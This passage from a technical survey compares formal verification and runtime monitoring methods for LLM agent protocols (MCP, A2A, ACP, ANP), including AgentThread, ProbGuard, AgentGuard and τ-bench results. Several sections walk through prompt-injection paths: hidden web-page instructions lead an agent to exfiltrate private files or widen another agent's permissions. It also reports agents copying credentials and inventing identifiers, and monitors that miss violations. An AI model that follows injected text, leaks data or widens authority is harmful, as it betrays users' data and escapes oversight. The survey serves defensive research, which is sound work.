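The size of the models may be a bigger limitation than the number of agents. AgentThread records 17 clauses and 6 transitions for A2A, while Lotfi and colleagues extracted 929 statements from the A2A specification and ended up with 76 transitions. They worked from a later version and recorded much finer detail, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but AgentThread's model clearly covers only a small part of what A2A agents can do. AgentThread also checks only invariants, so it does not check Allegrini and colleagues' requirement that every A2A call eventually gets a response.

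A pass also depends on how the researchers define the property. In AgentThread's matrix, A2A passes the check on proof of capabilities. But Lotfi and colleagues report that A2A agents describe their own skills and that the protocol cannot verify them, so a dishonest agent can claim a skill to receive confidential work. The two groups probably mean different things by proof, and they examined different versions of A2A. A developer who wants to rely on the pass would first have to read the invariant AgentThread checked.

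## AgentThread: failures that appear when protocols are combined

An agent can follow every rule of a protocol and still leak data when it uses several servers. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025), a report from a software security company, demonstrates this with an agent that uses two MCP servers. One server fetches web pages, and the other converts web pages and local files into a simple text format. A user asks the agent to fetch a page that contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, reads a private file through the second server and sends the contents to the attacker through the first. Each step is an ordinary tool call, and every message is valid under the protocol.

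*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, the AgentThread paper, presents the case as one in which two correctly functioning servers can produce a leak. In Snyk's demonstration, however, the file server had a flaw that let it read any file its process could open. Its maintainers fixed the flaw in May 2025. Correctly functioning servers can still produce a leak, because a server that reads only a project folder gives the agent everything in that folder, and the agent can send it out. Willison, a software developer who writes about LLM security, describes the dangerous combination as private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. With MCP, each of the three may come from a different server.

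Secrets can also cross between servers without an attacker. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave five LLMs 147 office and coding tasks on a test system with dummy credentials planted in its files and databases. When a task asked only for a summary, report or script that didn't require a credential, the agents still copied one in 11.5 to 41.3 percent of runs, depending on the LLM. Most copies stayed inside the user's own systems, so they were less harmful than Snyk's leak, but anyone who reads a report can see a password copied into it.

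### Joining two protocol models

To find such failures, AgentThread combines the models of two protocols into one. The combined model has four parts:

- all the moves of the first protocol;
- all the moves of the second protocol, under separate names;
- bridge actions, which carry state from one protocol to the other;
- properties that must still hold after the crossing.

The bridge is whatever software connects the two sides, such as the agent's host program or a relay. Li and Xie (2025), in *From Glue-Code to Protocols*, identify the main arrangement as an agent that accepts tasks over A2A and carries them out with MCP tools. In that arrangement, the bridge is the agent's own code, which neither the A2A nor the MCP specification describes.

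Each bridge has a contract, a finite list of what it may read, write or use. The list covers context, credentials, tools, consent, delegation and audit records. A much simplified action that turns an MCP result into an A2A task could look like this:

```
ForwardResult ==
  /\ "write_task" \in rights
  /\ result /= "none"
  /\ task'    = result
  /\ tainted' = (tainted \/ result = "hostile")
```

The first line allows the action only if the contract includes the right to write tasks. The last line marks the bridge as tainted once hostile text has passed through it. If TLC finds a violation, the counterexample shows where the text crossed and which right allowed it.

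Zheng and colleagues wrote the bridges themselves, and they label each bridge action as something a specification allows, something the deployment adds, or an attack. A counterexample that relies on an action added by the deployment applies only to real systems whose software does the same.

### From a web page to excess authority

The main counterexample combines MCP with A2A. A conductor, an agent that coordinates others, receives MCP tool results and delegates tasks over A2A. Suppose the conductor is allowed to read and change a user's calendar but has given a hotel agent permission only to read it.

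| Step | Event | Bridge tainted? | Hotel agent's rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The conductor asks an MCP server for a hotel's web page | no | read |
| 2 | The server returns the page with a planted instruction, and nothing removes it | no | read |
| 3 | The bridge copies the text into an A2A task | yes | read |
| 4 | The bridge widens the hotel agent's permission | yes | read, change |

Step 4 breaks the rule that a tainted bridge must not give any agent more than its original grant:

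tainted → rights(hotel) ⊆ original(hotel)

It also leaves an incomplete audit trail. The MCP side may log the page request and the A2A side may log the task, but neither log includes the bridge. An investigator would see two normal events and no record of how the page led to the wider permission. *AgentRFC* states the missing requirement as an invariant: at least one protocol's audit trail must include every bridge operation.

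The single-protocol checks had already found the unfiltered tool output and the unlimited delegation. The combined model also shows how they connect. The earlier A2A counterexample required a dishonest agent, but this one works even if every agent is honest, as long as the attacker controls a web page.

To prevent this run, the system needs a record of which rights the user meant the hotel agent to have. The obvious repair to A2A, letting agents delegate only rights they hold, is not enough on its own. It would still allow step 4, because the conductor holds the right to change the calendar.

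The taint variable shows that hostile text reached the bridge before the permission changed, but not that the text caused the change. Showing causation would require comparing this run with one in which the page was harmless, but an invariant is checked against only one state at a time. If users can approve wider permissions, the rule above would also reject an approval that happened to follow a tainted page, so a practical version would need an exception for approvals that come directly from the user.

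### How live LLMs behave at the boundary

The model checked by TLC includes the assumption that a tainted bridge can widen authority, and it can't be used to predict how often an LLM would widen it. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) measured a related behaviour with real LLMs. Each LLM received a synthetic customer record over MCP and could either send a message to a remote A2A agent or stop. The record began with a confidential label, a label saying it was public and fine to share, or no label. The rest of its substantive content was the same in all three cases.

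The table gives the number of runs, out of 40, in which the message contained an exact copy of at least one of six values from the record, such as a name or an access token.

| LLM | Confidential | No label | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 37 |

Claude's results mostly reflect whether it sent a message at all, which it rarely did when the record wasn't labelled public. Sharing a record labelled public isn't necessarily a mistake, but the label was part of the data, so anyone who could edit the record might be able to change what crossed into A2A. The test covered only one configuration and ten scenarios, and it missed paraphrased information.

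Mahapatra also tested whether a remote agent could get an LLM to use a state-changing tool by falsely claiming that someone had already approved it. No LLM requested the tool in 319 usable runs. The LLMs also didn't request it in the runs without the false claim, so we can't tell whether they rejected the claim or wouldn't have used the tool anyway. The results therefore don't show how likely step 4 is in practice.

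### Results for the eight combinations

Zheng and colleagues checked 43 security obligations in eight combined models and found counterexamples to 30.

| Combination | Obligations | Counterexamples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | The bridge widens an agent's authority |
| MCP and MCP, in a chain | 7 | 5 | Hostile text and misplaced trust pass down the chain |
| MCP and ACP | 4 | 3 | A request avoids a consent step |
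| A2A and ACP | 5 | 3 | The two sides define authority differently |
| A2A and A2A, federated | 4 | 2 | Authority grows between two groups of agents |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | Hostile text leads to a local action |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | A verified sender supplies unsafe content |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | A verified agent delegates too much |

The overall rate of 70 percent is hard to interpret because it mixes two types of obligation. Thirty-one of the 43 test whether combining the protocols creates an attack path. The other 12 check that the bridge follows its contract, for example by not inventing a login or hiding a delegation. Zheng and colleagues call these 12 positive controls, which suggests they expected them to hold, but they don't report how many did. If all 12 held, 30 of the 31 possible attack paths exist.

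The earlier results in *AgentRFC* fit this reading. It reported violations of 20 out of 21 invariants in five combined models, including all five invariants for chained MCP servers. AgentThread's chained model has seven obligations, and five fail. AgentThread's lower failure rate may therefore come mostly from adding obligations that were likely to pass. Another 40 invariants check that the combined models are well formed. They all pass, and the researchers rightly leave them out of the 43.

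Many of the failures involve an intermediary that one side can't see. Suppose a user connects to one MCP server, which passes some requests to another without telling the user. The user chose to trust the first server, but the second can now send text to the user's agent and may receive the user's credentials. A similar problem arises with A2A because the delegating agent can't see the other agent's MCP tools.

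Other failures occur when the protocols have different rules about consent and authority. A host might ask for the user's consent before it runs a sensitive MCP tool, but not before the same action through ACP. If the bridge can choose either route, it can skip the consent request without breaking any ACP rule. The same thing happens if one protocol treats a permission as temporary and the other keeps it until someone withdraws it.

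The two combinations with ANP fail even though ANP has the strongest identity checks of the five protocols. A verified identity shows who sent a message, but not which rights the sender may grant to others or whether the text is safe. An honest hotel agent, for example, may pass on a page that an attacker has edited. Encryption can even make filtering harder, since an intermediary can't read the encrypted text.

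MCP combined with the Agent Client Protocol doesn't fit neatly into any of these three groups, although Zheng and colleagues place every combination besides MCP with A2A in one of them. There, hostile text from a tool can lead a coding agent to change a file on the developer's computer. This can happen without a hidden party or a disagreement between the two protocols about consent, and the sender's identity may be irrelevant.

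### Which failures appeared in real software

Only two of the eight combinations have any evidence from software. The researchers ran four tests on chained MCP servers and five on MCP with the Agent Client Protocol. Four of those five only inspected code or data types, and the other ran the software and confirmed that planted text got through.

The other six combinations exist only as models because the researchers had no production bridge to test. These include MCP with A2A, the paper's main example. The paper says that nine of ten "MCP↔A2A behavioral findings" reproduce in software, but these come from checking the two SDKs separately. They confirm the weaknesses at each end of the path, and nobody has replayed the whole path.

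The two tested combinations account for 9 of the 30 counterexamples, so at least 21 were not tested on a combined system. The tests used a bridge written by the researchers. These tests show that the SDKs don't prevent the failure, but a real host might.

The same combination of MCP servers can be much riskier in one host application than in another. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) examined seven widely used MCP clients, including Claude Desktop, Cursor and Gemini CLI. It found that Claude Desktop had strong safeguards, while Cursor was highly susceptible to attacks in which one tool's description affects the use of another.

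### Who is responsible for each control

In the Snyk case, the web server handles network access, the file server reads files, the host selects tools, and the user interface may ask for consent. No specification makes any of them responsible for enforcing the rule that text from the web must not authorise reading a private file and sending it out.

AgentThread records this kind of gap systematically. For each control, it lists the relevant passage in the specification, how strongly the passage is worded, the party it names, and whether the SDK enforces the control. It contains 35 records for four protocols and leaves out the archived ACP.

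AgentThread found 32 gaps. In 18 of them, the specification names someone responsible for a control, but the SDK has no mechanism to enforce it. In a typical case, MCP clients should keep an audit log, but the SDK doesn't make them. The other 14 gaps include duties split between several parties and controls that nobody has. Only one security control, ANP's identity check, has both a responsible party and enforcement in the SDK.

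Zheng and colleagues say that only one protocol enforces a security-relevant control "in practice". This claim goes further than their evidence, because an application can add controls that its SDK lacks. The 18 gaps show how much work the SDKs leave to application developers, but not how many developers fail to do it.

The gap at the bridges is more serious because the specifications don't assign responsibility for it. According to the analysis, no protocol covers the bridge between chained MCP servers, an A2A conductor, or MCP tools inside a coding agent. That claim is slightly too broad for MCP, whose *Security Best Practices* discusses proxy servers that connect MCP to outside services and warns that attackers can use them to obtain authorisation without proper consent. This guidance covers an important bridge, but not the problem of hostile text that changes an agent's behaviour.

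The missing assignment also makes faults harder to report. A researcher who finds a path error in a file server can report it to the maintainer, as Snyk did. If the fault comes from combining components, each maintainer can correctly reply that their own component works as designed.

### What specifications, SDKs and hosts could fix

A specification can require controls that are now optional. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July release, still uses "should" for asking the user about sensitive operations, checking results before the LLM sees them, and logging tool use. Stronger wording would help, but the MCP specification can't set rules for an A2A conductor. The two projects would have to agree on shared rules, such as requiring a field that records a text's source and stays with the text when it crosses the bridge.

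They could also protect the handles that MCP servers use to keep state between calls. If an agent includes a handle in an A2A task, another agent may be able to use it. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance, servers that require a login should check the caller's permission on every call, so knowing the handle isn't enough. This is only design advice, and a server without logins has no caller identity to check.

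SDK developers are in the best position to close the 18 enforcement gaps. An SDK could block a sensitive tool until the application supplies a function for requesting consent. It could also write an audit log by default and mark all tool results as untrusted. It can't determine which files are private or what the user intended, because both depend on the application.

The host can do the most about combinations of MCP servers because all their results pass through it. One useful rule is

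G (send → ¬(untrusted ∧ private))

where "untrusted" and "private" become true when the agent reads material of that kind, and stay true for the rest of the session. The agent may read a web page or a private file, but once it has read both, it can't send anything out. This would stop the Snyk leak, provided that the host treats fetching a page as a way to send data. It would also block harmless work, such as reading a supplier's website and a private budget before emailing a colleague. The host could ask the user in such cases, though approval isn't a reliable safeguard. In another Snyk demonstration, a coding tool did ask for permission, but the request looked routine, and Snyk expected most people to accept it.

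Li and colleagues tested two less restrictive measures against accidental copying. The best prompt instructions reduced unnecessary copying to as little as 0.3 percent of runs, while the agent still completed 80.5 percent of its tasks. General reminders helped modestly at best, and the results varied between LLMs. In a small pilot with one LLM, a guard that tracked sensitive values outside the prompt also reduced copying, with no sign of lower task completion. The guard is more promising for a developer who may change LLMs because it doesn't depend on the new LLM following the same instructions as well as the old one.

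With A2A, no single host has access to the whole path. So a conductor has to limit the information and authority it hands over, and the calendar service has to check the hotel agent's permission itself.

### What checking pairs leaves out

AgentThread combines only two protocols at a time. Adding a third would greatly increase the number of states and make it harder to see which bridge caused a failure. The counterexamples are still valid despite this limit, as they are despite TLC's small bounds, but the 13 obligations that passed may fail in a larger system.

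Suppose a system fetches web text over MCP, passes it to another agent over A2A, and then sends it to a coding agent over the Agent Client Protocol. The bridge from MCP to A2A marks web text as untrusted, and the A2A agent never acts on marked text, so a check of MCP with A2A passes. The bridge from A2A to the Agent Client Protocol removes all marks, but a check of those two protocols also passes because, without MCP in the model, all text comes from a trusted agent. When all three protocols are connected, the web text reaches the coding agent unmarked, and the coding agent may follow an instruction in it.

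AgentThread's eight models don't cover every pair of protocols. Five protocols give 15 possible pairs, counting each protocol paired with itself, and seven of these aren't modeled, including A2A with the Agent Client Protocol. Some of the models also reduce MCP to a single session or a single tool response, so checking them can't reveal a failure that builds up over several responses.

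## ProbGuard and AgentGuard: checking agents while they run

ProbGuard and AgentGuard learn a model from recordings of what an agent does, whereas AgentThread builds its models from protocol documents and the other systems so far start from a plan, a workflow graph, a task description or a set of definitions. Because the recordings show how often the agent moved from one state to another, the learned model can include probabilities.

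This allows a monitor such as ProbGuard to try to intervene once a violation has become likely, whereas TraceFix's monitor and automata like Agentproof's react only to a step that breaks a rule. *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) introduced the system under that name, and the later version of the paper calls it ProbGuard.

### From recorded runs to a Markov chain

In one of the paper's examples, a household robot must never switch on a microwave with a fork inside. ProbGuard builds its model as follows:

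1. A developer defines the unsafe condition, which here combines two facts: the fork is in the microwave, and the microwave is on.
2. ProbGuard treats each combination of true and false facts as a state. Two facts give four states, and a fifth marks the end of the task.
3. It counts how often the recorded runs move from each state to each other state.
4. It converts the counts into probabilities.

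The result is a discrete-time Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. ProbGuard estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as

P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all recorded moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of different moves that are possible from i. Adding one to each count is called Laplace smoothing. Without it, a possible move would get probability zero whenever the recordings happened not to include it.

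PRISM, the model checker that VeriPlan also uses, then calculates the chance of ever reaching the unsafe state from the current one. In the microwave example, the chance is 4 percent at the start and 34 percent once the fork is inside. With a limit of 5 percent, ProbGuard intervenes before the robot switches the microwave on.

### How the threshold works

Suppose an agent is in a risky state. At the next step, it stays there with probability 0.1, becomes unsafe with probability 0.2 and finishes safely with probability 0.7. Let x be the chance that it ever becomes unsafe. Either this happens at once, or the agent stays and faces the same chance again, so

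x = 0.2 + 0.1x

x = 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 22.2%

The chance of remaining safe is therefore 77.8 percent. ProbGuard intervenes when this chance falls below a threshold θ. It would let the agent continue if θ were 0.7 and intervene if θ were 0.9.

With few recordings, smoothing can change the decision. Imagine that the recordings contain ten moves out of the risky state: three stayed there, seven finished safely and none became unsafe. Smoothing raises these counts to four, eight and one, which gives

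x = (1/13) / (1 − 4/13) = 1/9 ≈ 11.1%

The estimated chance of remaining safe is then 88.9 percent, so with θ = 0.9 ProbGuard would intervene even though no recorded run went wrong from that state. This is cautious, but it can cause false alarms in states that the recorded runs rarely reach.

ProbGuard can intervene in several ways. In "stop" mode, it ends the run. In "reflect" mode, it adds an alert to the LLM's prompt that names the rule, the current state and the evidence for the risk. The alert doesn't prevent the agent from carrying out the dangerous action.

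### The household experiment

Wang and Sun tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark, using an agent based on GPT-4o mini. They recorded 30 runs of each task to learn its Markov chain. The last column below shows the share of runs that were neither unsafe nor completed, assuming no run counts as both.

| Setting | Unsafe | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
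| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | 0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 21.9% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 37.5% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 74.5% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 87.0% |
| Reflect, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 38.2% |

The survey by Dantas and colleagues cites this study for a 65.37 percent reduction in unsafe actions. That figure is the relative reduction in the share of runs that were unsafe, not in the number of unsafe actions. In reflect mode, this share fell from 40.63 to 14.07 percent.

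Reflect mode at θ = 0.9 was safer and completed more tasks than stop mode at θ = 0.5, so warning the LLM seems better than ending the run. But the alerts probably didn't help the agent complete more tasks safely. Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed shares add to 100 percent, which suggests that the researchers counted a run as completed only if it was safe. If so, safe completions fell by about 12 percentage points with the alerts, and more than a third of runs ended with the task unfinished. Some of these may be good outcomes, because at least one of the paper's example tasks, heating a fork in the microwave, is itself dangerous.

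Wang and Sun compare ProbGuard's unsafe rate only with that of an unmonitored agent. They report that ProbGuard used 12.05 percent fewer tokens than AgentSpec, which checks each action against handwritten rules, but they give no unsafe rate for AgentSpec. A simple rule against switching on a microwave with metal inside might have prevented as many accidents as ProbGuard did.

### Early warnings and false alarms

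A second experiment used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten logic and doesn't use an LLM. ProbGuard warned of the violation in advance in all seven scenarios, which involved collisions and broken traffic laws. At θ = 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation. But at that threshold ProbGuard also raised a false alarm in every safe scenario, so its alarms didn't distinguish safe scenarios from unsafe ones.

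The results at θ = 0.3 are more useful because there were no false alarms. Warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and the shortest of these is too short for most interventions. Compared with the strictest setting of REDriver, an earlier monitor for self-driving cars, ProbGuard warned earlier in two scenarios, at the same time in two and later in three. The researchers don't report REDriver's false alarms, so this comparison doesn't show which monitor is better.

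### What the statistical guarantee covers

Wang and Sun prove that ProbGuard's estimates are "probably approximately correct" if it has enough recordings. Let p be the true probability that the agent remains safe and p̂ the estimate. The guarantee is

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ProbGuard's estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth with at least 95 percent confidence. If it estimates a 77.8 percent chance of remaining safe, the true chance could be anywhere from 67.8 to 87.8 percent, which is a wide margin when comparing the estimate with a threshold.

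For the household tasks, this guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs, depending on the task's Markov chain, but the experiment used 30. Wang and Sun acknowledge this shortfall and present the results as evidence that the monitor is useful with little data. The experiment supports the method in practice, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the monitors they tested.

The guarantee also depends on the chosen facts capturing everything relevant to the risk. Suppose a robot often puts a fork in the microwave with a plate of food. It may be far more likely to switch the microwave on if the user asked for a hot meal than if they asked it to clear the table. If the state doesn't record the request, ProbGuard gives both cases the same risk, and more recordings won't correct the mistake.

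Finally, the recordings have to come from the same agent doing the same kinds of task. Suppose an update to the LLM changes the risky state's probabilities to 0.1 for staying, 0.4 for becoming unsafe and 0.5 for finishing safely. The true risk rises to 0.4/0.9, or about 44 percent, but ProbGuard still estimates 22 percent because it doesn't update its model during use. A new tool could add moves that the recordings don't contain, and new tasks could change how often the agent makes the recorded moves.

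The drawback of using probabilities is that a learned model needs new recordings after an update to the LLM, unlike a model that treats the LLM as a free choice. *Beyond Component Testing*, a 2026 paper on validating agents, discusses this kind of refresh alongside other forms of monitoring, as part of keeping a system safe after release.

### AgentGuard: learning during the run

AgentGuard updates its model while the agent works, which should help it keep up with such changes. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) presents the tool as a proof of concept. A developer defines the states and actions and adds a logging call to the agent's code. Each logged event contains the state before an action, the action and the state afterwards. AgentGuard uses these events to estimate how often each action leads to each result.

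The model checker Storm regularly recalculates the answers to questions chosen by the developer. If an answer crosses a threshold, AgentGuard can alert a person or call a function the developer has supplied, for instance to end the run. In the paper's example, AgentGuard monitors RepairAgent, an LLM agent that fixes software bugs. The questions include how likely the agent is to succeed and how many more cycles it will need. A very high number of cycles may mean that the agent is stuck in a loop.

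AgentGuard's model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of action from the uncertain result of that action. This affects what the answers mean. In Koohestani's example, after RepairAgent forms a hypothesis about a bug, it searches the code 75 percent of the time and looks for similar function calls 25 percent of the time. Suppose that searching leads to a fix in 60 percent of cases and looking for similar calls does so in 20 percent. The agent's actual chance of success is

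0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

But AgentGuard computes the maximum probability of success, which assumes that the agent always chooses the best action, so the result is 60 percent. This is an upper limit on the probability of a fix, although Koohestani describes it as a prediction. For an unsafe outcome, the maximum is more useful because it gives the worst case.

Continuous learning can also be slow to reflect changes. Suppose 20 percent of 1,000 recorded uses of a tool ended badly, and an update then doubles the rate to 40 percent. If AgentGuard weights every event equally, its estimate after another 100 uses is (200 + 40)/1,100, or 21.8 percent. Discarding old events would make it react faster but leave less data for each estimate. The paper reports no measurements of how accurate the predictions are or whether they make an agent safer.

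*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the chance of breaking a policy when some of the checks are unreliable, without modelling the agent's behaviour. Suppose a message leaks private data only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses 5 percent of such messages. The chance of a leak is 0.25 percent if their mistakes are independent, but 5 percent if they always miss the same messages. The method doesn't assume independence, so its limit has to allow for the 5 percent case. It still needs accurate error rates for each detector.

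### Safe success on τ-bench

The safe success rate counts safety and completion together. It is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule along the way:

SSR = (1/n) Σ successᵢ × (1 − violationᵢ)

Here n is the number of tasks, successᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task i, and violationᵢ is 1 if it broke at least one rule. If ProbGuard's completed runs were all safe, as seems likely from the figures, reflect mode lowered the household agent's safe success rate from 59.38 to 47.74 percent.

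*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured safe success on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Agents must follow written procedures, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order. In the most closely supervised version, a verifier checked each proposed action against the rules and returned any violation to the agent for revision. The verifier was the same LLM as the agent with a different prompt, so this did not test formal verification.

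The study covered 2,970 runs with two small open-weight LLMs. The table compares agents without a verifier with agents whose verifier had access to the rules.

| LLM and domain | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, verifier | Safe success, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
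| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success stayed below 5 percent in all four settings. A third version, with a verifier that hadn't received the rules, reached 5.3 percent with GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, the highest result in the study.

The verifier did not cause these low rates, since safe success was just as low or lower without it, and overall success hardly changed. Agents rarely succeeded after the verifier blocked an action, as Sah and colleagues emphasise, but they also rarely succeeded when it blocked nothing. Runs with no rejections or tool errors succeeded 21.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.7 percent for runs with rejections but no tool errors. The clearest drawback was that agents with verifiers used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

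The 94 percent figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, where the verifier reportedly stopped 94.1 percent of proposals that broke a rule. Yet about 97 percent of the successful runs in that setting still contained a violation. Both figures could be true if agents made dozens of bad proposals per run, but across the study the verifiers rejected fewer than two per run on average. More likely, the 94.1 percent leaves out many violations that the verifier missed and only the later audit found.

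In most of the violations in the shop tasks, the agent had made up identifying details. The verifier read each request but couldn't reliably tell where those details came from. Sah and colleagues suggest using ordinary code to check that every identifier appeared earlier in the run, but they haven't tested this. Such a check would suit a formal rule well.

### Evidence from other studies

Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of the τ-bench result and gave it their lowest certainty grade. Several newer studies address the same question with different agents and tasks. In *AgentS4D* (2026), agents that work with files and office tools completed 93.73 percent of runs, but 70.65 percent of the completed runs were unsafe. This supports the claim that completing a task is a poor sign of safety, even for agents that usually finish.

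However, safe success can be much higher than 5 percent. *OSGuard* (2026) tested a computer-use agent on tasks with added risks and measured safe success of 62.2 percent both with and without a guardrail. The guardrail reduced unsafe completions only from 37.8 to 33.3 percent.

Stricter blocking can prevent more harm but also reduce the number of tasks agents complete. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a strict LLM judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 out of 949 but held back 78 percent of tool calls. On a separate set of office tasks, where no attack succeeded with or without the judge, it lowered task success from 26.4 to 16.3 percent.

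Enforcing rules doesn't always reduce task completion, at least when the rules are precise enough for a program to check. Agent-C, by Dantas and colleagues, makes the LLM generate an allowed tool call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, the share of behaviour that followed the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and task completion rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. Agent-C used a stronger LLM than the τ-bench study, so we can't attribute the better result to its method alone.

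## What each method guarantees for a deployed system, and what none of them checks

A clean result from TLC and a low risk estimate from ProbGuard support different conclusions, each valid only under certain conditions. Before relying on either, a company needs to know what the method checked and what keeps the running agents' behavior within the method's model.

| Method | What it checks | Source of the model | Property | Limits | What keeps the running system to the model |
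|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriPlan | One finished plan | GPT-4's translation of the plan | Rules the user confirmed | One path, and only a sample of the soft rules | Nothing |
| PlanBench experiment | One finished plan | An LLM's translation of the task and plan | The plan reaches its goal | One path | Nothing |
| Agentproof | A workflow graph | The developer's code | Six structural checks and rules about order | All single paths through a fixed graph | The framework that runs the graph |
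| TraceFix | Locks and messages between agents | An LLM's design | Four coordination properties | A fixed set of agents, usually three messages per channel | Prompts for the order of steps, a monitor for channels and locks |
| Khan's L1 runtime | Reads and writes of shared memory | Khan's definitions | No stale generation | Operations one at a time | A proof that the program follows the model |
| AgentThread | Public protocols, alone and in pairs | Records taken from the specifications | Security invariants | 12 operations, with few agents, sessions and messages | Nothing, though tests replay some counterexamples |
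| ProbGuard | One agent's risk at each step | Recorded runs | The chance of reaching an unsafe state | A few chosen facts | Nothing after the agent or its tasks change |
| AgentGuard | One agent's progress | Events logged during the run | Questions the developer sets | The developer's list of states and actions | Updates from the log |

Only Khan's runtime comes with a proof that connects the program to its model, and that proof covers a single kind of memory fault. Agentproof has a weaker safeguard against errors in its model. Its automata can also run on events from a live agent, so they may still detect a violation when the agent makes a move that the extractor missed.

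LLMs write the formal models in VeriPlan, the PlanBench experiment and TraceFix. In the first two, the model can misdescribe a plan that already exists. TraceFix has no earlier plan, so the main danger is that the agents won't follow the model.

### The guarantees and their conditions

Here is what a pass, or an estimate, from each method means once its assumptions are included:

- **VeriPlan:** If the confirmed formulas mean what the user meant, GPT-4 translated the plan correctly and the agent carries out exactly that plan, then the agent breaks no hard rule.
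- **PlanBench experiment:** If the LLM wrote every action, starting fact and goal correctly, and the actions work as described, then the plan reaches its goal at some point.
- **Agentproof:** If the extracted graph contains every move the program can make and labels every step correctly, then no single path through the workflow breaks the rules checked.
- **TraceFix:** If the agents do only what the checked design allows, and the design includes every retry, then they never deadlock, share an exclusive lock, or finish with a lock still held or a message unread.
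- **Khan's L1 runtime:** If every read and write of the shared data goes through the runtime, and Rust's standard lock works as documented, then no agent writes to memory after another agent has changed a value it relied on.
- **AgentThread:** If the records describe the protocols and the bridge correctly, then the property holds in every run within the stated limits.
- **ProbGuard:** If there are enough recordings of the same agent doing the same kind of task, and the chosen facts capture everything relevant to the risk, then the estimate is probably close to the true risk.
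- **AgentGuard:** If the logged events reflect how the tools behave now, and there are enough of them, then the maximum probability of success is roughly the best the agent could achieve.

### A purchasing system with seven faults

Suppose a company uses three agents to buy office supplies: a requester, a buyer and an approver. The requester asks the buyer over A2A for toner for the second-floor printer. The buyer searches a supplier's catalogue through an MCP server, reads the remaining budget from a shared record and sends a proposed order to the approver, also over A2A. The approver shows the order to a manager and returns the manager's answer. If the manager agrees, the buyer pays and writes the new balance to the record. Other purchases use the same record at the same time.

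| Fault | What happens | Caught by | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without approval | The buyer plans to search, choose, pay and update the record | VeriPlan | The user has confirmed a hard rule that approval comes before payment |
| Path around approval | A developer adds a shortcut to payment for repeat orders | Agentproof | The developer runs the coverage check and names the payment tool as sensitive |
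| Circular wait | The buyer locks the budget record and then the order file, while the approver locks them in the opposite order | TraceFix | The design includes both locks |
| Budget changed during generation | Another purchase spends money while the buyer prepares its order | Khan's L1 runtime | The buyer updates the record before it pays |
| Supplier text steers the payment | A catalogue page tells the buyer to pay into a different account | AgentThread, as a risk in the design | Someone adds payments to the model |
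| Wrong item | The buyer chooses toner for another printer, and the manager approves it | None | |
| Undeclared channel | The requester tells the approver directly that the order is already cleared | TraceFix's monitor | The message goes through a tool that the monitor watches |

The method from the PlanBench experiment might also reject the plan that lacks approval. If the LLM lists approval as a precondition of payment, the payment has no effect in the model and the plan never reaches its goal. Agentproof doesn't read the plan, but a graph that sends every payment through approval would prevent the buyer from carrying out the plan. TraceFix and Khan's runtime have no rule about approval. AgentThread would report that MCP only recommends asking for consent, but it would report the same for a good plan.

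If VeriPlan checks a plan for a new order, it would miss the shortcut that lets repeat orders reach payment without going through the manager. TraceFix could pass a design that contains this shortcut, because all the agents can still finish. Only Agentproof searches the whole workflow for such a route.

The circular wait doesn't appear in either agent's plan or in any single path through the graph. Khan's model doesn't include locks that the agents take for other purposes, and AgentThread's models contain neither of these locks. AgentGuard learns from logged events, and deadlocked agents produce none. TraceFix finds the fault and can give both agents the same locking order. Its monitor ensures that only one agent holds each lock at a time, and Xia and colleagues recorded no lock violations in any monitored run. But the locking order is only in the prompts, so an agent can still take the locks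 in the wrong order.

Suppose the budget record shows $2,000 and the buyer prepares an order for $1,500. Meanwhile, another purchase uses $1,000. The buyer pays and writes a balance of $500, although the company has overspent by $500. TraceFix's mutual exclusion check passes if each agent locks the record only while reading or writing it. The VeriPlan and Agentproof checks also pass, because the buyer takes the right steps in the right order.

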